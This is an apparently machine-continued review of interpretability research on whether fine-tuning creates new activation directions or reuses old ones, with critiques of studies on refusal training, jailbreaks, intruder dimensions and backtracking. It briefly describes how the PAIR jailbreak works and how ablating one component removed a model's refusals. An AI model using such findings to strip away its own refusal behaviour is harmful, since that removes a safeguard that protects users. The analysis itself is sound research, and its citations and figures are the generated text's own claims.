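Weight-change matrices can have very different effective ranks. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined the weight changes that turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model. The mean effective rank was 478 for the attention matrices and 1,522 for the MLP matrices. If the mean input $\mu$ dominates, even a high-rank update adds mostly the single vector $\Delta W \mu$, so these ranks don't imply that the activations changed along hundreds of directions.

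### A full application to Gemma 3

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, by Ruhaan Chopra, applies the centred procedure to Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google with 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of a fresh copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and producing structured tool calls. The first three had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50.

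Chopra then compared the models before and after training at layers 7, 13 and 22, on up to 100 held-out examples per task. The measures included the cosine similarity of the raw activations, averaged over tokens, and the cosine similarity of their SAE latents, using frozen dictionaries trained on the original model. The table gives the final values for layers 7 and 22. Its latents come from the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 entries. The last column gives the share of variance explained by the largest component that Chopra's feature-flip test flagged.

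| Task | Layer | Raw similarity | Latent similarity | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 78.7% |
| | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 32.6% |
| GSM8K | 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 68.0% |
| | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 89.3% |
| | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 20.3% |
| Tool calling | 7 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 74.8% |
| | 22 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 17.7% |

At layer 7, one component accounts for most of the variation, while at layer 22 the change is much more spread out. Chopra interprets this as a broad, simple shift in early layers and a more distributed rewriting of meaning in later ones. Another explanation is that later layers transform what earlier layers have added, which would spread the change over more directions even if training altered every layer in a similar way. The dominant component at layer 7 is also compatible with a shift in a constant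 direction. Centring removes only the average, so a shift that is larger on some tokens than on others would still produce one large component. A few tokens with extreme values could also produce one, since PCA is sensitive to outliers.

The feature-flip test identifies which latents a component would switch on or off. For each component, Chopra took 500 token activations from the original model and moved them by one standard deviation of the change along that component. A latent flips if it goes from zero to nonzero, or the reverse. Chopra flagged components with flip counts more than 1.5 standard deviations above the layer's average, and looked up descriptions of the ten latents that flipped most often for each.

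Two features of this test limit what it can show. The push is proportional to the component's singular value, so larger components will tend to cause more flips whatever they represent. The push also goes in only one direction, but a component's sign is arbitrary, and pushing the other way would flip a different set of latents.

The study concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones, but the evidence for this seems weak. The conclusion rests on a count of 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The count is always ten per flagged component, so the test flagged three components at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measures, however, both raw activations and latents changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7 for WildJailbreak, as they did for every other task.

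### Does latent similarity overstate the change?

After MultiNLI training, the activations at layer 22 had a raw similarity of 0.960 and a latent similarity of 0.557 (0.509 in the paper's introduction). Chopra takes the gap as a sign that stable activations hide a large change in what the model represents. The dictionary may instead exaggerate a small change.

Each latent in these dictionaries has its own threshold. Its output is zero if its score is below the threshold and the full score if it is above. With a threshold of 2, a rise in score from 1.9 to 2.1 raises the output from 0 to 2.1. Many small changes like this could lower the latent similarity considerably. They would affect the flip counts even more, because a flip counts the same whether the latent is barely active or very strong. Dictionaries that keep only the $k$ highest scores have a similar problem, because small changes in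 score can alter which latents are kept (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026).

Latents can also change a lot without any fine-tuning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to nouns in prompts to Gemma 3 models and compared the active latents at the noun. The changes in the active set corresponded poorly to human judgements of how much the concept had changed. The adjectives did not simply add a few latents to the old ones, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel.

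Raw cosine similarity probably understates the change. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. The large mean that activations share also hides some of the change. If 90% of each activation's squared length came from a part that training left alone, an overall cosine of 0.96 would mean a cosine of only 0.6 for the rest. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, even random ones, because a single early token dominated the average. Chopra averages the cosines of individual tokens, which prevents one token from dominating but does not remove the effect of large components within each activation.

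Neither number measures the change well, so its true size is uncertain. A useful control would add random vectors of the same length as the real activation differences and measure how far the latent similarity falls, but the study reports none. If the similarity also fell to about 0.56, the low figure would mostly reflect the thresholds. The comparison between layers is more reliable, since both measures show more change at layer 22 than at layer 7 for all four tasks.

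### From a component to a claim about the model

A principal component gives a direction and its share of the variation, but other evidence is needed to establish what the direction means. Components are perpendicular by construction, but concept directions need not be, so one component can mix several concepts. Chopra interprets components through the descriptions of nearby or flipped latents, which depend on the dictionary. At layer 22 of the tool-calling model, 42.5% of flipped latents seemed unrelated to any assistant ability with the smallest dictionary, compared with 12% with the largest. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests whether a system trained to describe single activations in words can also describe the difference between two. This is also a separate step that can introduce its own errors.

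The decomposition also can't show that a direction is new. In the example, centring gives $(0,1,0)$ whether or not the base model already used that direction, because subtracting the base activations removes that information. Fine-tuning can connect an old direction to new inputs, which changes the activations on those inputs and so appears in the decomposition too. This weakens Pan and colleagues' argument that the directions they find must have developed during safety training because a feature the model already had would need no update.

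A component that accounts for a large share of the variation may not cause the behaviour. In the example, the constant shift makes the model refuse inputs with the concept, but centring removes that shift. The only remaining component, $(0,1,0)$, does not contribute to the refusal. Nakamura found a milder mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using components from an uncentred SVD. The model refused 97% of harmful prompts before ablation and 84% after the first component was ablated. With the second component ablated instead, it refused 99%, even though that component accounted for more of the variation than any later one.

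## The view that fine-tuning adds new directions

Pan and colleagues hold that the components they describe developed during safety training, which is one version of the view that fine-tuning adds new directions. A direction is "new" here if it starts to carry information or affect behaviour during fine-tuning.

The strongest argument for this view is that pretraining may leave the model without directions for some of the distinctions that fine-tuning teaches. These distinctions, such as whether a request is a disguised attempt to get around a refusal, make little difference to predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning that rewards such a distinction would then have to add a direction for it, and the difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned models should include a direction unrelated to the old ones.

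Evidence for this view comes from the SVD of activation changes, dictionaries trained on activation differences, and the singular vectors of fine-tuned weights. Supporters can also cite latents found only in a chat model by crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on two models at once. None of the researchers involved says that fine-tuning only adds directions, so the view as stated here is stronger than any of theirs.

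### The safety residual space

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused many plainly harmful requests, to resist jailbreaks. The training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, many of them rewritten by known jailbreak methods, and 1,300 harmless ones. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), each for one pass over the data. The average harmfulness score of the model's answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05, and the model reached 90% accuracy at refusing the right prompts.

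The researchers then recorded one activation per prompt at each layer, at the first generated token, and fitted the matrix $M$ and offset $c$ described in the previous section. They call the result the safety residual space.

After supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, whatever share of the variation Pan and colleagues required the directions to explain. It peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the final layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the final layer, which they attribute to the more varied outputs that preference pairs encourage. The training targets may explain the contrast. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised targets were labels that marked each prompt as safe or unsafe, while the DPO targets were full replies. A model that only has to choose between two labels needs little more than one direction at its last layer. *Refusal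 geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) makes a related argument, attributing low-rank activation changes to refusals that begin with the same few tokens.

The largest component of the change, used as a linear classifier, predicted refusal with high accuracy in the later layers, while components of the trained model's own activations did not. The components of the change also had cosines near zero with the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method, even though several of them predicted refusal. To a supporter of the view, these components look like new directions because they matter for the behaviour, differ from the refusal direction researchers already knew, and can be found only by comparing the trained model with the untuned one.

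To interpret the components, Pan and colleagues measured how far each activation extended along a component and traced this measurement back through the network to the tokens responsible. In their example, a handwritten jailbreak prompt, the largest component at layer 14 responded mostly to the harmful subject matter, "divisive ideologies". The second responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and worked against the later component that drives refusal. The fifth responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. The sixth responded to the combination of "Imagine" and a request to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help".

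That last combination is typical of PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another complies. Removing the sixth component from the fine-tuned model's activations made it stop refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused other jailbreaks. Removing the largest component at layer 25 eliminated all refusals. Both interventions raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text only modestly, from 6.59 to 7.32 and 7.04. The untuned model's perplexity was 7.10. So at least some of these components have a fairly specific effect on behaviour.

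### Did safety training create these features?

Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that training has converged, meaning that the model predicts the target answers almost as well as any setting of its weights could. If some direction of change contributed nothing to those predictions, one could project it out of the model without making them worse. They argue that this would contradict convergence, so every direction in the space must help with the training objective. They combine this with their claim that existing features need no update, and conclude that the space is the span of the feature directions developed during safety training.

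The premise that training converged is doubtful here. One pass over 2,600 prompts in batches of 24 takes about 108 steps, and the learning rate is only $10^{-6}$. The scores show that the model learned the task well, but they don't show that its weights are near the best possible ones.

The proof also seems to fail if we grant its premise. If removing a useless direction leaves the objective unchanged, the model is optimal both before and after the removal, so there is no contradiction. Convergence rules out changes that make predictions worse, but it allows any number of changes that don't affect them, and gradient descent has no general tendency to remove these. Even if the theorem held, it would show only that each direction is useful, not that it is new, since old directions can be useful too.

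Pan and colleagues describe their space as the span of the changes that training makes, but the SVD leaves out the offset $c$, and so any constant shift. Their definition fits the map to harmful prompts. If they did this in practice, a shift common to all harmful prompts would be in $c$ and not in the safety residual space, and that shift might well be the main push toward refusal. As with Nakamura's centred counts, the many dimensions may be real, but they describe what remains after the largest shared change is removed.

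The map may also have been fitted to too little data. Each of its 4,096 output coordinates depends on 4,096 weights and an offset, but the training set supplies at most 2,600 activations per layer. Infinitely many maps therefore fit the data perfectly, so the singular vectors depend partly on how the fitting procedure chooses among them. Pan and colleagues do not mention a penalty that would single out one map. The interventions are somewhat reassuring, because arbitrary directions would be unlikely to control refusals of one particular jailbreak.

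The most serious problem with the view is that it relies on right singular vectors, which are directions in the untuned model's activations. If the second component at layer 14 responds to "fictional" and "hypothetical", the untuned model probably already represented fictional framing along that direction, and training connected it to refusal. A chat model that writes stories on request presumably distinguishes fiction from fact. Connecting an existing feature to a new output in 108 small steps also seems easier than building a feature from nothing. If training did create directions, the left singular vectors would be a better place to look for them.

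Pan and colleagues' directions could still be new in the sense that they began to affect behaviour only after fine-tuning, and the PAIR result is consistent with this. But people who think fine-tuning reuses old directions predict the same thing. Telling the two views apart would require projecting the untuned model's activations onto each component and checking whether the projections already tracked fiction, role-play and the rest. Components computed from the trained model's own activations failed, but this does not settle the question, because PCA can miss a feature that is present, as it did with Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor trigger.

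### Dictionaries trained on LoRA differences

Prasanth K (2026) compares whole dictionaries of directions in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. Prasanth K trained four LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-9B, with ranks from 4 to 32, on 10,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, then computed activation differences at six layers and trained a separate SAE on the differences for each adapter and layer. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses the same construction and calls it Diff-SAE.

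Each of these SAEs had 16,384 latents. Prasanth K compared them with SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the same base model, and found the closest base latent for each new latent. The cosine between a new latent and its closest match averaged only about 0.071. Between 0.01% and 0.02% of the new latents, or two or three per dictionary, had a match above 0.7. Prasanth K also took the top 256 principal directions of each dictionary and measured the principal angles between the two subspaces they span. These angles are 0° where the subspaces share a direction and 90° where they are perpendicular. The mean was about 74°, and none was below 20°.

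If the new dictionaries are accurate, LoRA training writes along directions that the base model's dictionary hardly covers. Prasanth K concludes from this that a safety audit that uses only base-model SAEs could miss what the adapter does.

#### The chance level

The study compares the average best match of 0.071 with an expected value for random vectors of about 0. That is the right expectation for a single random pair, but each latent's score is the best of 16,384 comparisons. The cosine between two random directions in 3,584 dimensions is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.0167. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the median of the largest of 16,384 such cosines follows from

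$$\Phi(t)^{16384} = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx 3.93, \qquad \frac{3.93}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx 0.066$$

The study reports medians between 0.066 and 0.067, so a typical latent matches the base dictionary about as well as a random vector would.

The principal angles need a similar correction. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space are not perpendicular, because each takes up a fourteenth of the dimensions.

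| Measure | Reported | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Mean principal angle | 74° | 77° |
| Share of angles above 70° | 66% | about 75% |
| Share of angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

Random subspaces of this size would have no angles below about 59°, so finding none below 20° provides very little information. On every measure that can differ from chance, the two dictionaries are slightly closer to each other than random dictionaries are. The mean best cosine exceeds its chance level because a small minority of latents match well.

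#### Untrained dictionary entries

A match at chance level could mean that LoRA training produced features in directions unrelated to the old ones, or that most latents in the new dictionaries learned nothing. An SAE's directions usually start out random, and in a standard SAE a latent's direction changes only on inputs that activate it, so a latent that rarely or never activates stays close to its starting direction. In these dictionaries, only about 10 to 42 latents were active on a typical token, and training used about a million tokens. Prasanth K does not report how many latents never activated.

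The second explanation seems likelier, and the numbers give a reason.

Activation differences are spread very unevenly over the 3,584 dimensions, so directions that an SAE had fitted to them should differ from chance by amounts that vary with layer and rank. But the reported medians are all within 0.002 of one another and of the random value.

Good reconstruction does not rule this out. The new SAEs reconstructed held-out differences with relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE can reconstruct well with directions that have barely moved from their random starting points. After 5% of training, most of its SAE's directions were still close to those points, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

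Some latents would match poorly even without fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. Some latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while others matched only a fairly unrelated latent. Prasanth K acknowledges that the LoRA study lacks this kind of baseline. Two SAEs trained on base activations would probably share far more than two or three latents, so the baseline might well show a real gap. It would not show whether new features or poorly trained latents caused that gap.

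Retraining the difference SAEs with several seeds would help with that. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how reliable a latent is by counting the other runs that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. A direction left over from random initialisation would almost never reappear in another run, so one could drop the latents that don't reappear and compare the rest with the base dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a filter that needs less compute, dropping latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine below 0.1. This filter would miss untrained latents whose encoder started as a copy of the decoder.

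#### Why a base dictionary fails on differences

Prasanth K also passed the activation differences through the Gemma Scope SAEs. The relative error was above 1 in every case, so the reconstructions were worse than a vector of zeros. Prasanth K takes this as further evidence that the differences lie outside what the base dictionary can represent.

But the base SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. An SAE adds a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction, which typically accounts for the average activation. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's cancels that average, so the bias becomes error. The error was highest at layer 5 (2.2 to 2.5), where the differences were smallest and a fixed error would be largest relative to them.

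An SAE also has trouble with differences that lie exactly along its own directions. If training raised an existing feature slightly, the difference might be too small to activate the latent. If training weakened a feature, the difference would point along the negative of its direction, and an SAE's scores cannot be negative. The cosine comparison also misses reversed directions. It uses the highest signed cosine, so a new latent that pointed exactly opposite to a base latent would count as unrelated to it. A fairer test would run the base SAE on both models' full activations and subtract the reconstructions, which cancels the bias. Another would fit each difference as a sparse sum of base directions with positive or negative coefficients.

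The study's remaining measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another. CKA between the base activations and the differences ranged from 0.05 at layer 18 to 0.69 at layer 38. Rotating either set does not change CKA, so CKA cannot distinguish old directions from new ones.

Another limitation is that the adapters produced no visible change in behaviour for the SAE findings to explain. Prasanth K found that outputs with the adapters were identical to the base model's on test prompts, which ruled out using steering to test what the directions do.

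### Intruder dimensions

A third line of evidence comes from the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They call a singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original matrix's singular vectors $x_i$:

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

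To count intruders, they compute the SVD of each matrix before and after fine-tuning. They compare each of the fine-tuned matrix's top ten left singular vectors with all the original ones, and count those whose highest similarity is below $\epsilon$. They then add up the counts over all matrices in the model.

In LLaMA2-7B, adapters with ranks up to at least 256 had intruders among their top ten singular vectors. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even at lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. The contrast also appeared in RoBERTa, a smaller, older language model, where LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy. LoRA at rank 2,048 behaved like full fine-tuning. As training went on, an intruder's singular value grew and its vector kept turning.

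Across RoBERTa training runs, Shuttleworth and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and forgetting, which they measured as a loss of general language ability. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, scaling the top intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse.

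This is good evidence that intruders have causal influence. It is weaker evidence that new abilities depend on new directions, because most of the intruders' size in that model was unnecessary for the task it had learned. But the result varies with rank. At rank 16, the model lost 15% of its accuracy after the same reduction, so the intruders there did contain part of what it had learned.

#### The strength at which intruders appear

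Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update has to be to produce an intruder. Take a square weight matrix with $p$ singular values $\sigma_i$, and add a rank-one update of strength $\theta$ whose two vectors point in random directions. If $\theta$ is small, the update disappears into the existing spectrum. Above a critical strength $\bar\theta$, a new singular value separates from the rest, and its singular vector points partly along the update. For a square matrix their condition reduces to

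$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{\varphi(z_0)}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{z}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_0$ is a point just above the largest singular value. If nearly all the other singular values are tiny, $\bar\theta$ is close to the largest one, so the update has to outweigh the strongest thing the matrix already does. If many singular values are large, $\varphi$ is larger and a weaker update is enough.

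Xie and Alanwar tested this on 18 adapters by scaling each update up and down and recording the strength at which the first intruder appeared. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers. Assigning every layer its adapter's median measured strength did as well (83%), though this requires running the scans first. Stronger evidence for the theory is that it could distinguish which layers would have intruders in the adapter as trained, with an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance). Real intruders typically appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

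The threshold explains the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned two models, the updates spread over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest direction typically had less than 1% of the critical strength. LoRA puts comparable energy into at most $r$ directions, and some of them cross the threshold.

Intruders therefore seem to result more from how an update is concentrated than from what the model learns. With rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruders ranged from zero in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral-7B, although both had trained on the same mathematics data. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced its share to 27%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. If each intruder were a new concept that the task required, removing most of them should have lowered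 the score.

#### The objection to cosine similarity

In *VeFA*, Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) object to defining intruders by cosine similarity. Reordering a network's hidden neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, changes its singular vectors but not its outputs. In their two-neuron example, the best cosine match between old and new singular vectors falls to 0.74. This objection matters less in practice, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and has no obvious way to reorder neurons.

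Shuttleworth and colleagues themselves point out a more basic problem. A vector can have a low cosine with every member of a complete set of perpendicular directions and still be a mixture of them. In $n$ dimensions, an even mixture of all $n$ directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, or about 0.016 for $n = 4{,}096$. The intruder test would count such a mixture of the old singular vectors as new.

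Wang, Gu and Huang therefore compare each vector with a subspace, the span of the original singular vectors that account for nearly all of the matrix's squared size. They call a vector an intruder only if almost none of its squared length lies in that subspace. In the models they examined, about two-thirds of the singular directions accounted for more than 99% of the squared size, so a random vector would have about two-thirds of its squared length in the subspace. It would be an intruder under the cosine test but not under their definition. When they projected LoRA updates back into the original subspace, the models often recovered performance they had lost on other tasks. The part of an update outside the subspace thus seems to cause some of that loss, however intruders are defined.

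#### New singular vectors and old concepts

A singular vector of a weight matrix describes how the matrix stretches its inputs. Like a principal component, it does not have to correspond to a concept, and a concept direction is often a mixture of many singular vectors.

Suppose the base model already has a refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is such a mixture for some matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. Fine-tuning adds $\theta\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}a^\top$ to $W$, where the unit vector $a$ responds to a new class of harmful requests. If $\theta$ is well above the threshold, the fine-tuned matrix will have a large singular vector that is close to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and unlike any singular vector of $W$. The algorithm will report an intruder dimension, even though the model is using a concept direction it already had. Distinguishing this case from a new concept would require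 the tests for reuse in the base model described earlier.

A model could also learn a new concept without having any intruders if the update is weak or widely spread, as in full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar also constructed updates that produced a new, separate singular value whose vector still resembled an old one. A low cosine may reflect old vectors mixing with each other. In all 9,840 cases they scanned, the leading singular values were too close together for a standard theorem to guarantee stable singular vectors.

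## The view that fine-tuning reuses existing directions

One view is that fine-tuning mostly reuses the directions the base model already has for the relevant concepts, and changes which inputs activate them or what later layers do when they are active. If so, intruder dimensions that reflect an old concept direction, as in the refusal example, should be common.

Pretraining text contains many examples of people refusing requests and correcting their own mistakes, so a model that predicts such text well probably represents both behaviours. Fine-tuning is much shorter, which favours reusing these existing representations. Training could reuse a direction by changing which inputs activate it or by changing how later layers respond to it, and steering can help distinguish the two. Steering with the direction should produce the behaviour in the base model if only the activating inputs changed,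 but only in the fine-tuned model if the later layers' response changed.

### Evidence from before 2025

The idea goes back to work on older models. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified 72 attention heads that let Llama-7B keep track of which object is in which box. In three fine-tuned versions, the same heads alone recovered 88% to 97% of the full model's accuracy, although the two versions trained on arithmetic also used many additional heads. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to avoid toxic text and found that the model kept its toxic capabilities but bypassed them. In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write positive text. Almost all the weights kept a cosine similarity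 of at least 0.9998 with their old values. Multiplying the activations of the most negative MLP vectors by ten lowered the average sentiment score from 0.80 to 0.43. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much, and for the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations.

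### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They often backtrack, abandoning a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try something else, typically after a word like "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second model is a version of the first that learned to reason through distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on text from a larger reasoning model.

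The distilled model generated reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences that backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through both the base model and the distilled reasoning model. For each model, they computed a vector by taking the mean activation at tokens shortly before backtracking and subtracting the mean at comparable positions across all the traces.

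The vectors worked best when they came from layer 10 of 32 and from tokens 13 to 8 positions before the backtracking began, usually the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from the tokens where backtracking began were less effective. The earlier tokens come before the "Wait" in question, so the vector cannot simply represent that word's presence.

Adding the base-derived vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often, and the reasoning-derived vector had about the same effect. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above chance.

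Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model uses this direction, but not the direction itself. The base model's activations already differed along it at these points in the text, so training did not have to create it. Adding the same vector at the same layer caused backtracking in one model but not in the other, so the difference must come from how the models process the vector after that layer.

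The direction is only approximately unchanged, since a cosine of 0.74 is an angle of about 42 degrees, though some of that angle may be noise. The inference about later layers is also somewhat weak, because Ward and colleagues added the vector to each model's own activations, which already differed. The base model may have lacked a second signal that must accompany the direction. Inserting the distilled model's complete activations into the base model would test for this.

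#### Controls

Ward and colleagues also steered the distilled model with the mean activation, random noise, a scaled copy of each activation, and vectors from sentences in which the model made deductions or set up the problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, although the noise made "Wait" somewhat more common.

The researchers measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". They judged about 83% of the sentences this measure flagged to be real backtracking. Against GPT-4o's labels, its precision fell from 63% without steering to 48% under strong steering, so part of the measured increase may be extra uses of "Wait" with no change of approach.

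The logit lens does not support the explanation that the vector produces the effect by directly raising the scores of words like "wait". At layer 10, the base-derived vector had no significant positive projection onto the unembedding vectors for "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at steering. Ward and colleagues conclude that the layer-10 vector represents something more abstract, which the distilled model uses as a cue to backtrack.

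The vector is a poor detector of backtracking, however. Ward and colleagues found that it was active on tokens throughout the traces, sometimes when the model did not backtrack, and that the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Steering also worked only at moderate strengths, not at small ones. They suspect that the vector is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking. So a direction from pretraining can contribute to the behaviour, but most of the mechanism is still unknown, and the result comes from a single pair of models.

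#### Confidence as a candidate concept

The more abstract concept might be low confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Each time a model proposed an answer, they appended a sentence that made it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference of means between high and low ratings.

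In Olmo 3 32B, subtracting this confidence direction right after a proposed answer raised the probability of a word like "Wait" by 0.36, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22. A direction computed from whether the model stopped or carried on had a similar effect on these words, but it could shift the stated confidence by only 1.1 points in total, compared with 4.7 for the confidence direction. This difference makes sense if confidence is a general concept that backtracking depends on. Cheng and colleagues experimented on finished reasoning models, so their results don't show whether the confidence direction existed before reasoning training or whether it resembles the vector from Llama-3.1-8B.

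### Reasoning behaviours before reasoning training

The vector from Llama-3.1-8B had no visible effect in the base model, but other base models seem closer to having the behaviour already. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B with a distilled reasoning model on mathematics problems. The pretrained model reconsidered its own reasoning in about 0.6% of cases. When it continued one of the distilled model's traces, cut off just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the distilled model reflected in almost all of them. In a two-dimensional UMAP plot, both models' activations just before a reflection formed a separate cluster from activations at similar tokens elsewhere, though UMAP can exaggerate how separate groups are.

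Zhu and colleagues could also steer the pretrained models, which seems to conflict with the result for Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening a reflection direction raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on the mathematics problems from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of its answers. But Zhu and colleagues amplified whatever component an activation already had along the direction and measured accuracy and length, while Ward and colleagues added a fixed vector and counted words like "wait". A base model could reason for longer and more accurately without backtracking in the style of a reasoning model.

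#### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, ran a more demanding test on nine pairs of models. They tried to turn each base model into its reasoning version using steering vectors alone, which builds on work in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) that controlled backtracking and similar behaviours in distilled models. The procedure has three parts:

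1. A very small SAE sorts the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
2. For each category, training finds a vector that pushes the base model toward the reasoning model's next token.
3. The base model writes an answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's SAE picks a category, and the base model receives the matching vector.

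Venhoff and colleagues tested this hybrid on three mathematics benchmarks. For the four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, it closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, the average was about 8%, or 11% including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, replacing the steering vectors with random ones made the hybrid less accurate than the base model, and choosing categories at random reduced the share of the gap closed from 77% to between 20% and 28%.

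Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. This fits the tendency of reinforcement learning to strengthen existing behaviour. However, the hybrid depends heavily on the reasoning model, which selects where to steer and toward which category, and the vectors were trained on its outputs. The 76% therefore measures what the base model's weights can do under close guidance. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that the optimisation failed to find good vectors.

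For the distilled Llama-3.1-8B pair, in which Ward and colleagues found the backtracking direction, recovery was between −5.5% and 1.2%. This is only weak evidence that distillation created new directions rather than reusing existing ones. I would expect the same result if the base model already had the direction and distillation changed how later layers respond to it, because steering the base model activates the direction without changing that response. The low recovery is therefore better evidence that distillation changed the weights that process these directions.

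Behavioural evidence also supports this view. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) started from a model that could already reason. Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking about the same but shifted it toward problems the model could solve, while supervised fine-tuning reduced backtracking generally. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work in which base models that already verified and backtracked benefited from reinforcement learning, while models without these behaviours benefited little from the same training.

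### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim about chat models that isn't limited to reasoning. They argue that instruction tuning leaves the model's set of features largely intact and changes when each feature is active, which they call feature drift. They also cite other researchers' finding that persona directions were already present in models before the training that made those models misbehave.

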